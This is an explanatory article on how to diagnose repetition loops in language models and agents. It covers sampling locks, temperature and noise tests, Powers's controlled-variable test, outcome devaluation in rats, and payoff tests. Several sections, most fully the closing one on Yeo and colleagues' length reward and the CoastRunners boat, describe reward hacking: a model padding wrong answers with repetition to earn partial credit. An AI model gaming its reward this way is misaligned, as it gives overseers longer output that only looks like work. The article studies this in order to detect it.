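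The table doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because Duan and colleagues also changed two sampling limits across the three settings and applied a mild repetition penalty throughout. The penalty probably does more against repeated sentences than against repeated digits. Once all ten digits have appeared in the text, it penalizes all of them, so it does little to shift the model from one digit to another.

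### How sampling limits can hold a loop in place

Most systems sample from only part of the vocabulary. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches p. Both methods are meant to exclude nonsense, but they can also exclude the tokens that would end a loop.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) starts from the fact that the text of a verbatim loop is known in advance, so the probability that the loop survives another round is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the repeated sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, the loop survives one more round with probability 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, and ten more with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, about 0.13. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, each of these tokens reaches the threshold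 by itself, so the sampler discards every alternative and the loop is certain to continue.

Chen and Wang call this a lock. They repeated short passages up to 200 times in the input of eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and calculated where locks occurred. With top-p set to 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages were locked throughout the last ten repetitions. Without a top-p limit, none of the passages were locked, although the chance of escape could still be tiny.

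When Duan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, they also set top-p to 0.9, which may have left no randomness once a loop of digits was firmly established. Their repetition penalty would have made it harder for the model to lock into a loop, but Chen and Wang prove that a penalty of limited size can't free a model once it assigns a high enough probability to the next repeat.

The effect of raising the temperature also depends on whether the software applies it before or after discarding tokens. The Transformers library applies temperature first, while llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, discards tokens first by default. In that order, a locked token is already the only candidate when the temperature is applied, so even a very high temperature can't break the lock. An investigator who raised the temperature in llama.cpp and saw the loop continue could easily mistake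 this for a strong preference in the model.

The test therefore works better with top-k, top-p and penalties switched off. For a verbatim loop, a more direct method is to calculate its chance of survival from the model's token probabilities. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) does this for 30 temperatures between 0.15 and 2, with sampled continuations as a check. The method doesn't work for loops whose wording changes, because their text isn't known in advance.

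Raising the temperature too far makes the result uninformative, though. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, had ten models write 16,000 tokens each. At temperature 2, unrestricted sampling produced what they call word salad from the first paragraph. They also had coding agents built on Qwen3.5-9B try to fix 100 software faults. At temperature 2, the agents fixed none with unrestricted, top-k or top-p sampling, because their commands soon became garbled. If a loop disappears under these conditions, the investigator can't tell which kind it was, because all other organised behaviour has disappeared too.

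Roush and colleagues got the agents working again with the top-nσ sampler, and the agents fixed 51 of the 100 faults at the same temperature. But that sampler typically leaves only one candidate token at each step, whatever the temperature, so a loop that continues under it at temperature 2 has been tested with very little randomness. The investigator should report how many tokens the sampler allowed as well as the temperature.

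### Entering a loop and staying in it

Rerunning a prompt from the beginning mostly tests whether the model enters a loop. Entering a loop may be easier or harder than leaving one. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), a paper on generating reviews of stories, compares entering and leaving loops in Qwen3-8B. The model looped on 14.5 per cent of 200 stories under greedy decoding and on 4.5 per cent at temperature 1.

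The paper also looks at the least certain point in each round of a loop, where noise is most likely to break it. In the median loop, the most probable token at that point had a probability of 0.39 early on and 0.92 later. Of 29 failures, 23 still had a real choice between continuations in an early round, but none of the 28 that lasted into later rounds had one by then. Noise can therefore prevent a loop that it would be unlikely to end once the loop is established. With top-p at 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.92 is the only one that can be sampled.

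In the toy task, noise also became less effective as the model grew more certain. Pipis and colleagues added a few looping walks to the training data, which raised the average number of jumps back at temperature 0.2 from about 6 to 34. Before that, the same temperature had been enough to end most loops fairly soon.

### Model size and later models

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and size, but they compared models from different families, which differ in training as well as size. For example, at temperature 0.6, an 8B Qwen3 model distilled from a later DeepSeek model looped on 15 per cent of LoopBench, while the distilled 32B Qwen looped on 50 per cent.

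Comparing models within a family reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Among the distilled Qwen models, the total loop rate falls with size, from 62 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 50 per cent at 32 billion. Among the Qwen3 models it stays near 30 per cent, because the larger ones loop less on sentences but more on digits. Duan and colleagues trace digit loops to repeated digits filling the recent text, and a larger network may be no less susceptible to that.

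Pipis and colleagues trained networks that differed only in size, with one, two and twelve layers, on an easier version of the toy task. Under greedy decoding, the networks jumped back an average of 53, 10 and 0 times, respectively. This supports the claim that a lack of capacity can cause loops, without implying that it causes all of them.

Later results are similarly mixed. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts a loop whenever a model returns to a line of reasoning it has already rejected, even if the wording differs. On failed attempts at the 2025 AIME problems, larger models looped less, but many attempts looped both with greedy decoding and with top-p sampling. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes models of 26 and 31 billion parameters that, on certain prompts, keep generating text until they reach the token limit. Doubling the limit from 4,000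 to 8,000 tokens did not help.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the clearest sign that damage alone can produce loops that persist when decoding becomes more random. It compressed Qwen3 models to two bits per weight, which saves memory but loses much of what the models have learned. When the temperature rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of the 32B version's responses that looped fell from 29 to 18 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 61 to 65 per cent. The 8B version's accuracy stayed at 16 to 17 per cent, and almost all its responses looped or hit the length limit at both temperatures. Nobody had rewarded the compressed 8B model for looping. The experiment did not test temperatures above 0.6, which might have broken some of the loops.

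### Noise in what an agent observes

Outsiders can't always set a model's temperature. OpenAI, for example, fixes it at 1 for o1. Another way to add noise to an agent is to make its observations less reliable. Zenkri and Brock (2026) did this in *Probing an Embodied LLM* with a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox. It has four moving parts, each with two positions, and some parts block others. The agent has to work out how they do so by trial and error, and it has 20 moves to free one particular part.

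An agent that used o1 to choose a real robot arm's moves did best when it saw ordinary camera images and worst when it received an exact description of every part's position. It solved 80 per cent of trials either way, but needed up to 11 moves with images and up to 15 with the description. It misjudged the results of about 22 per cent of its moves with images and about 5 per cent with the description. Zenkri and Brock suspected that these mistakes helped the agent.

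They tested this in a simulation with another model, GPT-4o. After each move, the simulation reported the opposite of the true result with a probability set at levels from 0 to 60 per cent. The puzzle did not change. They ran 30 trials at each level. The agent succeeded in 23 per cent of trials when all reports were accurate. The success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that figure when 40 per cent of the reports were false, then declined.

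The agent also looped least when 40 per cent of the reports were false. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop when a sequence of at least three moves occurred more than once in a trial. With accurate reports, about 80 per cent of trials contained a loop. At the 40 per cent level the figure was about 26 per cent lower, so most trials still contained one. Across the experiment, loops and success were negatively correlated, with a coefficient of −0.69.

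A plausible explanation is that a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the agent sees the same situation again and makes the same choice. A false report makes the situation look different. But the correlation doesn't show that fewer loops caused the extra successes, because the false reports could have affected both. A comparison with an agent that chooses its moves at random would help, since reports that are false 40 per cent of the time are only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Zenkri and Brock also note that their models are no longer state of the art and all come from one company.

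Another reason false reports are a less clean test than temperature is that they change what the agent believes its moves achieve. An agent that was repeating moves for their results would react to that too. If the loop stops, the investigator can't tell whether the noise interrupted a stuck loop or the agent gave up on moves that no longer seemed to work.

### What the result is evidence for

The calculation for verbatim loops shows a basic limit of the temperature test. A loop's chance of surviving depends on the probability of each token and on the sampler, not on how training produced those probabilities. Suppose that a reward, rather than a failure to tell exits apart, had given the jump back its probability of 0.30 and left 0.14 for each exit. The walker would still jump back every time under greedy decoding and 48 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5, so the two loops would respond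 to temperature identically.

A loop that vanishes under moderate noise is still somewhat more likely to be a stuck loop. Training keeps reinforcing a rewarded loop, so after enough reinforcement its tokens should have probabilities close to 1 and the loop should survive the noise. But a loop that earned little reward, or earned it only late in training, might not have such high probabilities and would then vanish as easily as a stuck one. It is hard to say how often this happens, because none of these experiments included a loop known to have been rewarded. The evidence for a stuck loop is stronger if the loop also occurs mainly on hard problems and the model keeps making the same errors after leaving it.

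A loop that persists when decoding is made more random doesn't necessarily serve an objective. The sampler's limits may be keeping the model in the loop, the model may have become almost certain of the next repeat, or, as with the compressed 8B model, the network may be too damaged to do anything else. Before treating persistence as a sign of reward, an investigator should rule out these explanations by removing the sampling limits and checking whether a version of the model from before reinforcement learning loops in the same way.

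If a higher temperature stops a model's repetition but its answers stay long, that doesn't establish that training rewarded length. The OpenThinker students showed this pattern, and the toy task shows how errors in learning can produce it without any reward for length. Easy problems offer a better comparison. A model that wanders because it can't find the next step should answer them briefly, whereas one that training has rewarded for length should pad those answers too.

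## Disturbing and interrupting the loop

An investigator learns little from seeing a loop return after a small push, because a limit cycle does the same. The thermostat with the delayed reading, for example, returns to a swing that achieves nothing. How the system returns is more informative. If it repeats its earlier actions, a habit or a mechanical cycle is enough to explain the return. If it changes its actions in a way that restores the same result, that result is probably what keeps the behaviour going.

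### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher Ernest Nagel described two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Persistence is the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. A dog walking home shows persistence if it resumes its walk after a car scares it off the road, and plasticity if it squeezes through the hedge when it finds the gate shut.

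Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, note that philosophers have long looked for necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness without agreeing on any. They postpone that search and study goal-directedness empirically, as a matter of degree with at least two partly independent components. This suits loops, which can be extremely persistent without being at all flexible.

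Reaching the same end from many starting points is only weak evidence that a loop serves an objective, since a marble reaches the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the rim. Finding a way around an obstacle is stronger evidence, since a marble that meets a wall on the way down stays there.

Barandiaran and Rama also argue, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, that a goal-directed action either ends in recognised success or coherent abandonment, or continues in a way that remains sensitive to the goal. An agent that reruns a failing test until it passes and then stops fits this description. Microsoft's Phi-4 models, which solved easy problems and then endlessly repeated a sentence about producing the answer, don't fit it if the answer was their goal. But an objective such as earning points has no natural end, so a boat that never stops circling may still be pursuing it.

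### Powers's test for the controlled variable

The control theorist William Powers turned the idea of restoring a result into an experimental method. He argued that people and animals vary their actions to control what they sense. In a foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989), Richard Marken explains that the surroundings keep disturbing the results of actions, so if the actions didn't vary, their results would repeat only by chance.

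Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, demonstrated this with a control stick and a short bar of light on a screen. The bar's position was the sum of the stick's position and a slowly changing random number that the person couldn't see. When practised people tried to hold the bar level with a row of dots, it typically strayed by about 2 per cent of its full range. Their hand movements almost perfectly cancelled out the changes in the hidden number.

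In another experiment, which comes closer to a loop, Powers asked people to move the bar up and down in a slow, steady rhythm. At first the hand and the bar moved alike, so an observer could have taken the rhythm for a habit of the hand. Once the hidden disturbance began, the bar kept its rhythm while the hand movements became irregular. A fixed habit would have kept the hand regular and made the bar irregular. Powers judged the rhythm by eye, which he considered good enough for a demonstration but not for serious work.

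The actions and the result can even have different shapes. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes a computer demonstration in which a participant uses a mouse to trace a white dot around a rectangle. The program changes how the mouse moves the dot, so the participant's hand travels in an almost perfect circle. Participants believe they are moving the mouse in a rectangle, and it still feels that way after they learn the truth. Someone who filmed only the hand would look for the purpose of the circle, although the participant didn't intend to make one.

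Powers's method, the test for the controlled variable, has five steps:

1. Guess a quantity that the system may be keeping at some value.
2. Choose a disturbance and work out how it would change the quantity if the system did nothing about it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the quantity changes as predicted, the system isn't controlling it. If the system's actions cancel most of the change, it probably is.
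4. Check that the system senses the quantity by hiding it, which should make control fail.
5. Repeat the test with other quantities that normally change along with the first.

Powers and colleagues point out that, unlike in an ordinary experiment, seeing the predicted effect here counts against the hypothesis, because control would have prevented the effect.

Powers applied the test to a screen with four bars, all moved by a single stick and each subject to its own hidden disturbance. He asked people to choose a bar and hold it steady, then identified their choice from the variance of each bar's position, a measure of how widely it varies. If the stick's effect and a bar's disturbance are unrelated and each have a variance of 100, the bar's position should have a variance of 200. If the observed variance is only 4, the stick must be cancelling the disturbance.

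Powers summarised the comparison in a stability factor, which is zero when behaviour leaves a quantity uncontrolled and negative when behaviour steadies it. The factor was typically between −4 and −9 for the chosen bar. For the other bars it was close to zero in ten-minute runs but ranged from −1 to +1 in short ones, so an investigator shouldn't rely on a brief trial. The person lost control of the chosen bar when Powers covered it with cardboard, but covering the other bars made no difference.

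Correlations between actions and outcomes can point to the wrong quantity. In another demonstration from Powers and colleagues, a participant controls either the position, the shape or the orientation of a ball. The mouse movements correlate best with the two aspects the participant is not controlling, because successful control removes most of the variation from the controlled one. An investigator who picked the outcome most correlated with a repeated action could therefore reject the right candidate.

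The fifth step matters because several quantities can look controlled when the surroundings stay the same. *Just Following Instructions* describes an experiment in which people adjust the size of a disk shown among other disks. They seem to be controlling the disk's size until the surrounding disks vary, which shows that they are controlling the relationship between the disk and its surroundings. In CoastRunners, hitting targets and earning points normally go together, so an investigator would have to separate them before deciding which one the boat controls.

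### Choosing a disturbance for a loop

A system can control a quantity without controlling how that quantity swings. Suppose a steady draught makes the room with the slow thermostat lose an extra 0.05 degrees a minute. The room now warms by 0.15 degrees a minute with the furnace on and cools at the same rate with it off. After the ten-minute delays, the temperature swings between 18.5 and 21.5 degrees instead of 19 and 22. If the furnace had kept to its old schedule of 15 minutes on and 30 off, the room would have lost 2.25 degrees in every cycle. The thermostat prevents that loss, so it is controlling the temperature, but nothing restores the original swing. An investigator who tested only the temperature might wrongly conclude that the swing had a purpose.

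The test can also reveal a proxy objective. Powers and colleagues describe research in which a loudspeaker played the sound of rushing water near beavers. The beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker, which suggests that they control the sound of running water. Beavers normally quiet that sound by stopping a leak, but covering a loudspeaker with mud doesn't hold back any water.

A habit of putting mud wherever water can be heard would explain this too. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by using a loudspeaker that mud doesn't muffle. A beaver controlling the noise should eventually try something else, whereas one with only the habit should keep adding mud. Similarly, halving the effect of the boat's steering would make its usual turns too wide. A boat pursuing target hits should turn the wheel further, while one with a fixed sequence of turns would miss.

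Powers similarly changed his control stick so that its effect on the bar was up to three times as strong near the edges of the screen as at the centre. Most people noticed nothing and held the bar as steadily as before, although this required different hand movements.

A system may have learned in training how to respond to a disturbance, so a detour may itself be a rewarded habit. Powers faced a similar objection when a critic suggested that people were memorising his regular, wave-shaped disturbances. He switched to random ones and never repeated a pattern. An investigator should likewise use disturbances that the system is unlikely to have met in training, but not ones so strange that it can't respond sensibly.

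Powers's test also assumes that the system keeps a quantity near some level. For an animal that presses a lever for food, he predicts

presses per hour = n(r − f)

where n is the number of presses that each pellet costs, r is the number of pellets per hour that the animal maintains, and f is the number it gets free. At 20 presses a pellet, an animal that maintains 10 pellets an hour makes 200 presses. With four free pellets it makes 120, and with ten it stops. Powers says that this agrees with observation. In research cited by Powers and colleagues, rats kept eating 20 to 25 grams a day when the price of a gram rose from 20 presses to 1,000, which means that they went from about 400 or 500 presses a day to at least 20,000.

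Reinforcement learning often rewards a system for getting as much as possible, with no upper limit. Free points would then give the boat no reason to slow down, so continued circling would not be evidence that it isn't pursuing points. A more informative test for such a system is to block its usual route to the outcome and see whether it finds another.

### Why repeated text is hard to leave

Loops of text also persist because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in their branching-graph task by making one in a thousand training walks go back and forth between the start and the junction forever.

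A calculation for an ideal predictor shows why so few examples are enough. An ordinary walk gets from the start to the junction with probability 0.7, and a looping walk always does, so when the walker first reaches the junction, the odds that it is on a looping walk are about 1 to 700. Each further round trip, back to the start and out to the junction again, has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on an ordinary walk and 1 on a looping walk, so it multiplies the odds by about 4.8.

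At first, the predictor gives the jump back a probability of 0.30, the same as in an ordinary walk. The probability rises to 0.39 after three round trips, 0.84 after five and over 0.99 after seven, because the repetition has become evidence that more will follow. Pipis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn the same thing from the few documents in their training data that repeat a passage many times.

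A self-reinforcing loop involves positive feedback, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. Control relies on negative feedback, which opposes the change. An investigator can test for the difference by pasting extra copies of the repeated sentence into the text. A model that was keeping its answer near a certain length should then write correspondingly less, while a self-reinforcing loop should become harder to leave. The test is uninformative if the model was making its answer as long as possible, because it would have no reason to write less.

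Small changes in the probability of each token have a large effect on how long a loop lasts. Suppose a loop has a cycle of 30 tokens, and each token continues the loop with probability 0.999. The loop then gets through a full cycle with probability 0.999³⁰, or about 0.9704, and breaks during it with probability of about 0.0296. On average it lasts 1/0.0296, or about 34 cycles, including the one in which it breaks. If each token's probability were 0.99, the average would be about 4 cycles, and at 0.9999 it would be about 334.

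A limit of 30,000 tokens leaves room for 1,000 cycles of 30 tokens. If each token has a 0.999 probability of continuing the loop, the loop has practically no chance of lasting that long, and at 0.9999 the chance is only about 5 per cent. So if a model regularly fills the limit with a loop of this kind, either its probabilities are even closer to 1 or the sampler is discarding the alternatives.

### Interrupting a language model

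Repetition alone can keep a loop going, so the investigator should find out how much the loop depends on the text already written. The table lists changes that help locate the cause.

| Change | If the loop ends | If the loop continues or returns |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a neutral sentence | The loop depended on the most recent text | Older text, the prompt or the weights also support it |
| Insert the suspected missing step | The model was probably stuck at that step | The model can't use the step, or something else causes the loop |
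| Ban the repeated phrase | The loop depended on that wording | The model is repeating an idea or reaching the same outcome another way |
| Delete the repeated text | The repetition was sustaining itself | The remaining text, the prompt or the weights lead back to it |
| Restart from just before the loop | The model entered partly by chance | The earlier text, the prompt or the weights make entry likely |
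| Give the same text to another model | The cause lies in the first model's weights | The text or the task may trap both models |

The investigator should compare the effects of the two kinds of inserted sentence. In the letter-pair problem, the investigator could tell the model in one run that no pair may consist of two letters from H to L, and in another run insert an irrelevant remark of the same length. If only the useful sentence ends the loop, the model was probably stuck because it lacked that step. If both end it, the interruption itself may have been enough.

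The wording of the neutral sentence also matters. Duan and colleagues compared 50 samples that looped with 50 that didn't, and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually common just before a loop. The model also often proposed trying again before it began repeating itself. An investigator who inserts "Wait, let me think again" could therefore be adding the sort of text that leads into loops.

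If the investigator bans the exact phrase and the model switches to a paraphrase, the result is ambiguous. A model that was pursuing length might do this, but so might a stuck one, since sentence loops can begin as repeated ideas in varied wording. Measuring the length of the answer may not help, because any loop that runs to the token limit produces the longest possible answer. The investigator could instead allow another way of making the answer long, such as adding worked examples, and see whether the model uses it after the ban. A new kind of padding would be better evidence that the model was pursuing length than a paraphrase would be.

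Deleting repeated text and restarting are almost the same for a chatbot whose loop comes at the end of its output. They differ for an agent, because deleting a record of commands doesn't undo what the commands did. If an agent has filled a disk with copies of a file, the disk will still be full after someone clears the agent's history. A proper restart also restores the files and programs to their earlier state.

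### Giving the same text to another model

Pipis and colleagues combined a restart with a change of model in the letter-pair problem. QwQ-32B continued the small model's text in five greedy runs and did not loop in any of them. That text already contained several rounds of restatement, so some repetition in the context was not enough to make the larger model loop.

Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, and the researchers ran it five times only because small computational differences can change the result. QwQ-32B produced just two distinct continuations, so the sample was effectively smaller than five. One continuation reached the correct answer, and the other missed a case and undercounted. The evidence that the small model lacked a step comes mainly from the 50 continuations sampled at each temperature. At a temperature of 1, GPT-5 found a useful insight in 32 of the teacher's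 continuations and 8 of the small model's, up from 1 at a temperature of 0.7. The insights were therefore improbable for the small model but not completely beyond it.

Switching models doesn't distinguish a stuck loop from a rewarded one. If training had rewarded the first model for restating things, a second model without that training would also escape the loop. QwQ-32B differs from its student in both size and training, so its escape doesn't show which difference mattered. A better comparison is a copy of the same model from before the suspect training.

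Duan and colleagues' measurements give some idea of what such a comparison could show, although each model wrote its own text from the beginning. On LoopBench, the base version of Qwen3-8B, before its reasoning training, looped on digits in 21 per cent of responses and on sentences in 2 per cent. The finished reasoning model looped on digits in 19 per cent and on sentences in 10 per cent. Rewards in the later training therefore probably don't explain most of the digit loops, since the base model already looped on digits about as often. They could explain some of the sentence loops, but so could learning from long reasoning texts full of restatement.

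### When the loop comes back

If the investigator wipes everything except the original prompt and the model loops again, the old repetitions can't have caused the new loop. The cause must lie in the weights, the prompt or, for an agent, the environment. Self-reinforcement may still keep the new loop going once it has begun.

A stuck system can also resume its loop after a wipe, so the loop's return is not evidence that it serves a proxy objective. A model that can't find a step in a proof still can't find it on a fresh attempt, so it may restate the same facts and start looping again. Likewise, an agent that keeps trying to download a file from a broken server will probably resume after a wipe, since the server is still broken. The investigator should therefore run the fresh attempt both with the obstacle and without it. If the loop returns only when the obstacle is there, the system was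 probably stuck.

How quickly the loop returns after a wipe may also help tell the two apart. A stuck loop should tend to rebuild gradually, because the model's certainty grows as the text repeats. A heavily rewarded loop should be close to certain from its first round, because its probability comes from training, not from the copies in the context. This is a prediction, and a lightly rewarded loop could rebuild as slowly as a stuck one.

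Wiping the context can even cause a loop, because a system may need its history to avoid repeating itself. In one version of the branching-graph task, Pipis and colleagues trained a network on walks that were slightly less likely to take an exit they had already tried. Under greedy decoding, the trained network reached the goal every time and never took the same exit twice. Erasing its record of earlier visits would leave it unable to distinguish the exits it had tried from the others. An agent that loses the record of a failed command could repeat the command for the same reason.

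A summary can shorten the history and still record what has failed. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues tested this on agents that work by typing commands. These agents rarely recovered once they began to loop. Their actions became steadily more predictable, starting tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition. Restarting from just before the first repeated command may therefore not go back far enough to remove the cause.

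Summarising the history reduced the share of looping runs from 26.7 to 24.5 per cent for Klear-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter agent, and from 13.7 to 9.6 per cent for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Adjusting the temperature during the run reduced the share slightly more, to 22.9 and 8.2 per cent, but Duan, Shieh and colleagues considered summarising more stable and better at preserving accuracy in strong models.

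These results are only weak evidence that the history sustains loops. Most of the looping remained after the summaries, especially in the smaller agent, where the rate fell by about a twelfth. Also, a summary removes repeated wording, shortens the context and may draw attention to a failed approach, and any of these could reduce looping. To separate these effects, an investigator could compare a summary that lists the failed commands with one of equal length that leaves them out. If only the list reduced looping, the agents would have needed a better record of what they had tried, not just the removal of repeated text.

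## Changing what the loop brings about

In a payoff test, an investigator changes what a loop brings about, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the behaviour changes in response.

Testing a loop by changing what it brings about is hard, because a system must detect the change to respond to it, but a change it detects in the middle of the loop may also disrupt a habit. For example, removing the targets that the CoastRunners boat hits would alter the view that may be triggering each turn of the wheel. If the boat then left the lagoon, it might have been pursuing the targets, or it might have lost its cue. Psychologists who study animal learning had the same problem with rats and found a way around it.

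### Outcome devaluation

A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. It may press because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. As long as the rat likes the pellets, it behaves the same either way. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes how researchers including Adams and Dickinson began in the 1980s to tell the two explanations apart by making the reward undesirable, a method called outcome devaluation.

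Bouton (2021) describes the usual design in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. Once the rat has learned to press the lever, the experimenter gives it pellets on their own and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The rat develops an aversion to the pellets. A comparison group receives the same pellets and injections on different days, so it doesn't connect them. Both groups can then press the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

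Psychologists call the pressing a goal-directed action if the rats with the aversion press less than the comparison group, and a habit if they press just as much, even though they would refuse to eat the pellet they are working for. The rats learned about the change somewhere else, so the lever and the box look the same as before.

The test has to take place without food. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, devaluing the food did not change how often rats pressed when no food came. When pressing delivered the food again, one group of rats whose food had been devalued pressed much less, probably because the nauseating food punished the habit directly. An experimenter who had tested only with food would have mistaken this habit for a goal-directed action. The rats in the devaluation groups also visited the food tray less than the others did, which showed that the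 treatment had made them dislike the food even though they kept pressing.

A gentler method is to let the animal have its fill of the reward before the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice spent 45 minutes drinking either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. Each mouse was tested once after each flavour and drank similar amounts of both. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because they were about equally full both times.

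Habits tend to form with practice, but the amount of practice is a poor predictor of whether a habit has formed. Bouton reports that rats can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses when the lever is available for long stretches. When presses paid off only during a 30-second tone, pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses, meaning that the rats pressed for the sake of the pellets. The predictability of the reward mattered more. With the number of rewarded presses held equal, pressing became a habit if every tone brought at least one pellet, but stayed goal-directed if only half the tones did. Neural networks may not form habits in this way, but an investigator can't assume that a heavily trained loop has become a habit.

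Failure to respond to devaluation also has more than one cause. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluation had no effect on rats with two or eight training sessions, reduced lever pressing after 16 sessions and again had no effect after 31. Rats with 31 sessions clearly preferred the lever they had trained on to an unfamiliar one, as expected of an ordinary habit, while the least-trained rats treated the two levers much alike. An AI system that ignores a changed payoff may, like the least-trained rats, have learned too little about what its actions do.

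For an AI agent, the equivalent of testing without pellets is to stop further training and keep surprising results out of the loop. A language-model agent reads the results of its earlier actions, so results that suddenly look different may break a habit, much as the nauseating food did. It is better to give the agent the information beforehand. If an agent keeps rerunning one software test, for example, the investigator could state in the task instructions that this test no longer counts and leave the test's output unchanged. Asking the agent separately which tests count would then serve the same purpose as the food tray, which is to check that the agent has taken in the information.

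### Retraining the system or testing it as it runs

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock to criticise the approach of Orseau and colleagues, which looks only at what a system actually does and so could classify the rock as an agent.

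Their main example is a mouse that stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows this should choose left. The figures also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the mouse now slips three-quarters of the time. If both things change at once, right is the better choice again, and a mouse that still goes right has revealed nothing. A payoff test on a loop has the same requirement, which is that the loop must no longer be the best way to get the suspected outcome.

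Under this definition, the process that made a system can be an agent even when the system itself is not. Suppose someone rebuilds a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished network, because its weights are fixed and most such networks would act differently only after retraining.

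An investigator can run the payoff test in two ways. Retraining the system with a changed reward shows whether training selected the loop. Changing the outcome while the trained system runs shows whether the system is pursuing that outcome now. Kenton and colleagues draw a related distinction between changes made before a policy is chosen, which the policy can adapt to, and changes made afterwards without the agent's knowledge.

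A network with fixed weights can still respond to a change during a run if the change shows up in its input. For example, a network trained on thousands of mazes with the exit in different places may head for the exit wherever it appears. But it can't respond to a change in a reward formula it never sees.

The two versions can give any of four combinations of results.

| After retraining with a changed reward | When the outcome changes during a run | Likely explanation |
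|---|---|---|
| The loop disappears | The loop continues | A rewarded loop that runs as a habit |
| The loop disappears | The behaviour follows the outcome | A pursued loop that training selected |
| The loop remains | The loop continues | A stuck or copied loop, or the investigator changed the wrong outcome |
| The loop remains | The behaviour follows the outcome | A loop pursued for something the changed reward did not affect |

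Retraining on a changed reward needs a comparison run, because a stuck loop may also disappear if the extra training teaches the model the step it was missing. Training a second copy for just as long on the old reward would show whether the new reward made the difference. A rewarded loop can also survive the change, and be mistaken for a stuck one, if the network has stopped trying anything else, since training can't reinforce alternatives that never occur. Retraining from an early copy of the network, or from scratch, reduces that risk.

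### Repetition learned from a length reward

The clearest language-model case comes from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Yeo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a reward that depended on both the correctness and the length of its responses. Correct answers always earned more than wrong ones, and shorter correct answers earned the most. Wrong answers lost less if they were longer, because Yeo and colleagues wanted the model to think for longer when it was unlikely to succeed. A response that reached the maximum length received a separate penalty.

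This can reward padding, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points if it is very short and 1 if it is nearly at the limit, while a wrong answer loses 3 points if it is very short and 1 if it is nearly at the limit. Padding a very short answer to nearly the limit then loses one point when the answer is right and saves two when it is wrong. On a question that the model gets right one time in ten, padding gains an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 points. On one it gets right nine times in ten, padding loses an average of 0.7 points. With these numbers, padding raises the average score on any question that the model gets right less than two-thirds of the time.

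After enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

They then compared two training runs that used the same length-dependent reward, one of which also penalized repeated n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens). The run with the penalty produced shorter reasoning and better scores on the test problems. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole response, presumably because this made it clearer which part of the response was at fault.

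This is good evidence of a rewarded loop, but the comparison of the two runs is weaker evidence than it may seem. Training against almost any behaviour tends to reduce it, whether it began as a way to earn reward or as a failure to find the next step. More looping on hard questions doesn't distinguish these causes either, since Pipis and colleagues found it in a model they believed was stuck. The stronger evidence is that the repetition appeared as training went on under a reward that favoured it. Yeo and colleagues also observed that lower accuracy during training went with more upward pressure on length and more repetition, as the calculation above would predict.

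Removing the extra credit for long wrong answers, while leaving repetition unpenalised, would be a more direct test. Yeo and colleagues trained models with a simpler reward that gave one point for a correct answer and did not depend on length. Those models also lengthened their reasoning until it ran past the limit, and their accuracy collapsed. Growing length alone therefore doesn't show that a reward for length is responsible, so the investigator would have to compare the amount of repetition under the two rewards.

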